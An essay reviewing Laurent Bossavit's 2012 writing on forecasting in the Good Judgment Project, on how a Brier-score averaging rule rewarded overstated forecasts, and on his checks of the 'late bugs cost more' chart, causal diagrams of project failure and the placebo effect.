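Bossavit's sixth tool, which he thought felt "a little like cheating", is to consider the loss function, the rule that sets the penalty for each kind of error. When the Kismayo question opened, government forces were preparing to attack the town. If they succeeded, the question would close within days, and his first forecast would make up nearly all of his score. If they failed, the question would probably stay open until November, and he could switch to a low probability so that many good days would outweigh the few bad ones. He therefore gave a forecast of 90%, which was higher than he believed.

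A calculation with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose he really believes that the attack has a 75% chance, that its result will be clear after 10 days, and that the question otherwise runs for 30. If the attack fails, he goes to 0% at once and is right to. His expected score for an opening forecast of $q$ is then

$$0.75(1-q)^2 + 0.25 \cdot \tfrac{10}{30}\, q^2$$

An honest forecast of 75% gives a score of 0.094, while 90% gives 0.075, the lowest available. The Brier score is still proper for any single day, but errors in one direction count in full and errors in the other count for a third, because the number of days in the average depends on the outcome. The organisers could have removed the incentive by averaging over all 30 days and giving everyone a perfect zero for the days after an early close.

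The scoring allowed other tactics too. In the comments on *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project* (2015), a forecaster from a later season explained that anyone who skipped a question received the median score of those who had answered it, so forecasters could gain by choosing questions on which the others were likely to be overconfident. The forecaster also found that waiting often helped, since many questions arose from crises that soon eased. Tournament scores measure both forecasting skill and some skill at playing the tournament, and Bossavit was open about using both.

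### Results, training and new competition

In a comment under the first of the two forecasting posts, he reported that he had beaten his team's average on 15 of the 16 questions scored so far. Someone with an even chance on each question would do that well about once in 3,900 tries. One question was whether Kuwait would begin parliamentary elections before October 2012. In mid-August he put the chance at 40%. In early September he lowered it to 10%, because nobody had set a date and an election takes at least a month to organise. A week before the deadline he lowered it to 5%. Several team-mates, who could see his forecast, then entered figures between 15% and 51%. Later in the project he led his team, and his score was better than any other team's median.

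This looks like the low waterline he had predicted, but there are other explanations. Most forecasters can beat the average if a few do badly. If eight people score 0.1 and a ninth scores 1.0, the average is 0.2 and eight of the nine have beaten it. Some of his rivals also put in little effort. One participant who commented on his post rarely updated old forecasts and hardly took part in the second season because they disliked the new website. Bossavit wrote several paragraphs of reasons with most of his forecasts, after up to an hour of searching. In the AI Impacts list, which is in rough order of importance and confidence, making more predictions on the same question comes second and deliberation time third. Use of "the outside view", which is close to his reference classes, comes much lower.

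The best evidence that such advice can be taught comes from a randomised trial within the project, which Kokotajlo (2019) describes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Over the tournament's four years, forecasters given a training module of about an hour had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's. Because the training was assigned at random, greater enthusiasm among the trained group can't easily explain the difference.

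The module overlapped with Bossavit's advice. He says that reference classes were part of the project's training, and that its feedback to participants had encouraged notes like the one on Colombia. The trial therefore supports his claim that a few basics help, but because it tested them together, it can't show which of his six tools matter. The gain is very good for an hour's work, but much too small to explain a rise from fifth on a modest team to first. Effort, practice and some natural ability probably helped him more than the six tools.

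Some people claim that AI systems have surpassed Superforecasters, the project's name for its best performers. Good Judgment replies in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody has yet had both groups forecast the same questions at the same time, under the same rules and with the same information. The company grew out of the project and sells Superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer. Its objection is still good, because the term $p(1-p)$ in the expected score depends on the question, not the forecaster, so even a perfect forecaster will score worse on uncertain questions than on easy ones.

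The waterline, though, depends on the typical competitor, not the best one. Anyone can now ask an AI model for a base rate, or for the ways an event might fail to happen, and get a usable answer in a minute, so Bossavit's first three tools are unlikely to give the advantage in an open tournament that they gave him in 2012. Many offices are probably different, because people there seldom state a probability at all. Bossavit thought this was the first thing to fix. After an argument in the comments about whether predicting world events was worth the time, he proposed a "tool 0", which was to forecast, since nobody gets better at it without doing it.

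## Checking accepted claims in software engineering and medicine

In three LessWrong posts in 2012, Bossavit examined the evidence for claims that educated people regard as settled. Unlike a forecast, a textbook claim has no date on which everyone learns whether it was right, and people can repeat it for decades without checking it.

### The inverted chart

The first claim is that a software bug costs more to fix the later somebody finds it. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) traces this to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1976 drew the cost as a line that climbs steadily through the phases of a project. A programmer who had worked on NASA's Space Shuttle software recalled regularly hearing the claim used to justify requirements reviews, design reviews, code reviews and "review reviews".

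In *Diseased disciplines*, posted on 7 February 2012, Bossavit first told the story as if it were about a deadly disease and the age at which doctors detect it. He revealed near the end that it was about software, hoping that readers who had been outraged about medicine would stay outraged.

Many authors supported the claim by citing a 1999 conference paper by Robert Grady. Bossavit took a long time to find a copy because the publisher had lost some of its archives and several people who had cited the paper no longer had it. The paper was a set of slides with no text to accompany them, and its chart differed from the one everybody drew.

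The usual chart shows how the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements (the statement of what the software should do) depends on when it is found. Grady's chart shows how the cost of fixing a mistake after release depends on when it was made. A grid with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Each number is the cost of a fix relative to fixing the same mistake immediately.

| Mistake made in | Found in requirements | Found in design | Found in code | Found in test | Found after release |
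|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Design | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Code | | | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Test | | | | 1 | 5 |

The usual chart shows the top row and Grady's shows the right-hand column, so they share only the corner cell. The column here matches the pattern Grady reported, in which the oldest mistakes cost the most to fix after release. But a requirements mistake here costs no more to fix during testing than on the day it was made. Grady's slides therefore can't show that the cost of fixing a mistake rises steadily the longer it goes unfixed, even if the figures are accurate.

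The figures were doubtful too. Bossavit found a 1989 article by Grady that probably describes the same study, since Grady had retired by 1999. According to the article, the study "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects" and used averages from several other studies instead. If it is the same study, people who cited the slides as new confirmation were partly citing older research again.

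Bossavit suspected that Karl Wiegers was the first to miscite Grady, in a book on requirements from 2003 or 2004. Wiegers had at least read the slides, and he sent Bossavit a copy. Bossavit was "pretty damn sure" that the people who cited the slides afterwards had not read them.

### What a late bug costs

Several commenters thought the mix-up hardly mattered, because both charts suggest that a mistake causes more trouble the longer it goes uncorrected, as any programmer would expect. Bossavit answered that this vague agreement was the problem, since people who already believe a conclusion stop looking closely at the studies.

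The shape of the curve also affects what a team should do. In one commenter's experience, costs stay fairly flat until a bug gets past the final tests, when it can suddenly do expensive harm. If so, a team should work on its final tests instead of trying to do everything as early as possible. Another commenter cited a study at IBM in which fixing a bug cost about $25 during coding, $100 when assembling the program, $450 in testing and $16,000 after release. The first two steps multiply the cost by about four and the last by about 35, which looks more like a jump than a steady rise.

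A better objection was that Bossavit had focused on the citations when the worse problem was that nobody had said what they were measuring. "Cost" might mean the programmer's time or all the damage the bug does. One commenter imagined a bug that stops colour-blind people from using a web service. Fixing it would take five minutes, but leaving it would lose about $83,000 a year. Bossavit agreed that people often confuse the two costs and that the older papers were vague about them. He still put the citations first, because a name and a year in brackets seemed to act as "a powerful narcotic" on his colleagues.

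He also doubted that anyone could easily collect better data. A commenter described a recent bug in their own work, where a function that accepted numbers no larger than 1 sometimes received 1.00000001 because of rounding. The mistake was made early in a long project, yet fixing it took only a few minutes once the commenter had located it. This one case goes against the rule, but Bossavit was more interested in how a researcher would recognise it as a bug. After some questioning, the commenter guessed that a dozen broad rules would cover 99% of bugs, but that a computer couldn't reliably apply them.

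Later research mostly supports Bossavit's doubts. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021), Tim Menzies and colleagues looked for the steep growth in later phases that most developers believe in but didn't find it. The reviewer then checked four undergraduate textbooks, and all taught the exponential increase. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* accepts that costs grow but dismisses claims that they grow by orders of magnitude as "hand waving". It adds that early detection costs money too. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but willing to try a running program. The steep curve is therefore a poor general rule, though late bugs may still be expensive to fix.

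The post grew out of *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, the book Bossavit was then writing, which examines the bug claim at greater length, along with similar claims. He kept looking for sources, and in July 2021 Slashdot reported on his search for the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", the supposed origin of a chart in which bugs cost 100 times as much to fix once the software is in maintenance. He concluded that the institute was an internal training programme for employees. Any original data dated from 1981 at the latest and perhaps from 1967. Many publications had cited a textbook by Roger Pressman as the authority, which hid how weak the evidence was.

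Someone asked Hillel Wayne, who teaches mathematical methods for preventing bugs, whether catching defects earlier makes them cheaper to fix. Wayne looked into the research and reported in a personal newsletter, Computer Things, that a web search turns up many articles repeating the 100-fold claim, all with the same chart. Wayne had a good commercial reason to believe the claim, but concluded that the common knowledge was wrong.

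### Is software engineering diseased?

Bossavit concluded from the affair that software engineering as a whole is "a diseased discipline." One commenter asked him to delete the sentence, arguing that a single mistake couldn't justify it. Bossavit replied that the case was typical. He had found similar problems with the "Cone of Uncertainty", a chart of how estimates are supposed to improve during a project, and with the claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst.

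Bossavit had started his investigations about a year earlier with the claim about programmers, after reading a chapter on it in the collection *Making Software*. One of his early articles carelessly implied that the chapter's author had cheated. He later decided that the author had used the bad citations in good faith, which worried him more. A commenter who had followed that dispute thought that several mediocre studies pointing the same way gave the claim reasonable support, and that Bossavit had shown only that people cited them sloppily. Bossavit admitted that he might be the one whose judgement was clouded, and offered to continue the discussion by email.

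The critics were right that he hadn't established the verdict. Anyone who looks for bad claims will find some in any field, and the number found doesn't show how common they are. Bossavit's own forecasting method would have started from a reference class, such as a random sample of much-cited claims. Another commenter came closer to this by quoting a survey of computing papers from 1993. Of the papers whose claims needed evidence from observation or experiment, 40% had none. The figure was 50% in software journals, but only 15% in an optical engineering journal. The survey does support Bossavit, although it measured missing evidence, not false citations, and was already almost twenty years old.

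Someone else objected that software engineering isn't an academic discipline. Its main research conference drew 827 people in 2008, when the United States alone had 1.3 million software engineers. Bossavit replied that the field has journals and that the conference had been running since 1975. The attendance figures also suggest that the research could be poor without most programmers noticing.

### Who gets the blame for a failed project

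Even perfect records wouldn't prove that delay makes bugs more expensive to fix because, as one commenter noted, bugs in complicated code both take longer to find and are harder to fix. Another commenter said their father, a surgeon, had a similar complaint about research on early detection of cancer. He said researchers tend to assume that a small tumour was caught early, but it may be small because it grows slowly, and slow-growing tumours are less dangerous anyway.

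A causal diagram helps people notice such alternatives. It has a label for each quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly influences another. In the bug example, arrows might go from complexity to both the time before discovery and the cost of repair. With only these two arrows, late bugs cost more on average, but finding a particular bug sooner saves nothing. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, a primer on LessWrong, uses a survey in which people who exercise less weigh more. An arrow in either direction would fit, because lack of exercise might cause weight gain or heavier people might find exercise less rewarding.

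Bossavit's *Causal diagrams and software engineering*, posted on 7 March 2012, examines the first "law" in a handbook from the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation. The law blames most project failures on deficient requirements. People often support it with the Chaos Report, a survey in which IT executives gave "Incomplete Requirements" as the leading cause of failure. The executives gave these opinions after their projects had ended. Bossavit's diagram therefore separates what happened from what they reported:

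```
ACTUAL REQUIREMENTS ---------> ACTUAL OUTCOME
        |                       /      |
        |            (blame)  /        |
        v                   /          v
REPORTED REQUIREMENTS <----     REPORTED OUTCOME
```

The survey measures only the bottom row of the diagram. The law is about the arrow across the top, but the diagonal arrow could produce the same answers, because an executive whose project has failed would rather blame the people who wrote the requirements than their own management. Bossavit concluded that the survey supports an opposite "law" equally well, in which project failures are the main source of reported deficiencies in requirements.

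Suppose that 50 projects fail and 50 succeed, and that half of each group had poor requirements, so that requirements made no difference. After the failures, all 25 executives who had poor requirements mention them, and 10 of the others blame their requirements unfairly. After the successes, only 5 of the 25 with poor requirements mention them. In the survey, complaints about requirements then appear in 70% of failures and 10% of successes, which makes the "law" look very convincing.

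Bossavit's remedy was to ask executives at the start of each project whether their requirements were complete enough. An answer given before the outcome can't be an excuse for it, so the diagonal arrow disappears. In the invented example, if the executives judged their requirements correctly, complaints would be equally common among failures and successes.

The best criticism was that people don't learn what is wrong with their requirements until they are well into the project, so the early answers would be free of excuses but might also contain little information. The critic suggested asking the people who wrote the requirements why the project failed, since they would be biased in the opposite direction. Bossavit seems not to have replied. His design also leaves out a possible common cause, because a badly run company may both write poor requirements and manage its programmers badly. Executives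 there could correctly report poor requirements at the start, and the projects could then fail because the programmers were badly managed.

He also chose a convenient target, since the handbook doesn't cite the Chaos Report. He refutes a popular piece of evidence for the law, but the handbook may have had better evidence. The weakness he found is common, though. Varajão and Trigo observe in *Assessing IT Project Success* that published success rates, including those in the Chaos reports, are typically based on participants' perceptions.

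Causal diagrams have since become a research subject in software engineering. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) surveys papers from 2010 onwards that use them, and Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Software Engineering*, propose a programme for the whole field. Some researchers now use programs to draw the arrows from data, but the results can be unreliable. In *Shaky Structures* (2025), more than half of the arrows changed when the graphs were made with slightly different methods. Bossavit drew his arrows by hand, using facts he didn't need a data set to establish, such as the order of events and people's wish to avoid blame.

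### What the sugar pill does

In September 2012 Bossavit published *Fallacies of reification*, about the placebo effect, the improvement that people attribute to a treatment with no active ingredient. Reification means treating a label as if it must name a real thing. Someone who explains a recovery as the "placebo effect" but can't say what caused it is close to level 0 on the scale of understanding.

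In a placebo-controlled trial, one group takes the drug and another takes an identical-looking dummy pill. The second group usually improves too. Bossavit listed several possible reasons, including that many illnesses pass by themselves. People often join a trial when they feel worst, so their next measurement is likely to be better whatever they take (regression to the mean). Patients in trials may also follow medical instructions more carefully, and they may report the improvement they think they should feel. The dummy pill causes none of this, so he preferred to call this group's total improvement the "control response".

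In a hypothetical trial, three groups of 100 people have colds. After a week, 80 of those who took a drug have recovered, as have 70 who took a placebo and 68 who took nothing. The drug accounts for ten recoveries and the placebo for two at most, but people who talk about the power of placebos often mean something like the 70. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher made the idea famous in 1955. His review of fifteen trials found that placebos brought relief in 35% of cases. According to *The Myth of the Placebo Effect* in The New Atlantis, these trials compared placebos with real treatments. That comparison can't show how many of the 35% would have felt better anyway.

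Commenters answered with studies in which injections worked better than pills, and pills of one colour better than another. Natural recovery shouldn't depend on the colour of a pill. Bossavit looked up some of the sources and found that a review of the colour studies called their results "inconsistent". The claim about injections came from a single 1961 article, in which blood pressure changed significantly after dummy injections but not after dummy pills.

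He pointed out that this doesn't make the difference between the two groups significant. Suppose blood pressure falls by 10 points after injections and by 6 after pills, each with a standard error of 4. The first fall is 2.5 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test, and the second is only 1.5. But the difference between them is 4 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$, so chance could easily produce it.

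Placebo pain relief was harder to dismiss. One commenter quoted evidence that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can block the relief some people get from a placebo. If patients were reporting relief only to be polite to the doctor, naloxone should make no difference. iCog describes pain relief as the best-studied and most widely accepted placebo effect. Bossavit readily granted that expectations affect suffering, but wanted to separate this from healing. He cited an acupuncture study in which patients said they felt better but their grip was no stronger.

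That distinction is useful, but for a patient with a headache, feeling better is most of what the treatment is for. Bossavit's original opening denied that the placebo effect exists. A member who agreed with most of his detailed position called this a "lazy over-generalization", then reversed their vote after Bossavit changed it to say that there is much less to the effect than people tend to think. The revised claim is much easier to defend. Bossavit wrote that the few studies designed to isolate a placebo effect, for instance by including an untreated group, had not confirmed one when pooled. That is a good reason to doubt broad healing powers, but an average over many conditions can hide a real effect on one of them, and the naloxone results suggest that pain is such a case. The wider argument was still going when Clearer Thinking released its podcast episode *Could the placebo effect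 be bullshit?* (2025).

Another member defended the label as handy shorthand. They had spent years wondering why badly controlled experiments on a memory exercise showed large gains, and could name expectation as one cause only after dozens of studies. Bossavit thought a ready-made name discourages people from doing that work. Beatrice Golomb had made a similar complaint on Edge in 2011, calling the careless use of such labels the "Dece(i)bo effect".

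Bossavit was most annoyed that some of his friends used the placebo effect to justify buying sugar from pharmacies at a huge markup. A commenter who did believe in the effect replied that placebos work even on people who know what they are taking, so his friends could buy their sugar at the supermarket.
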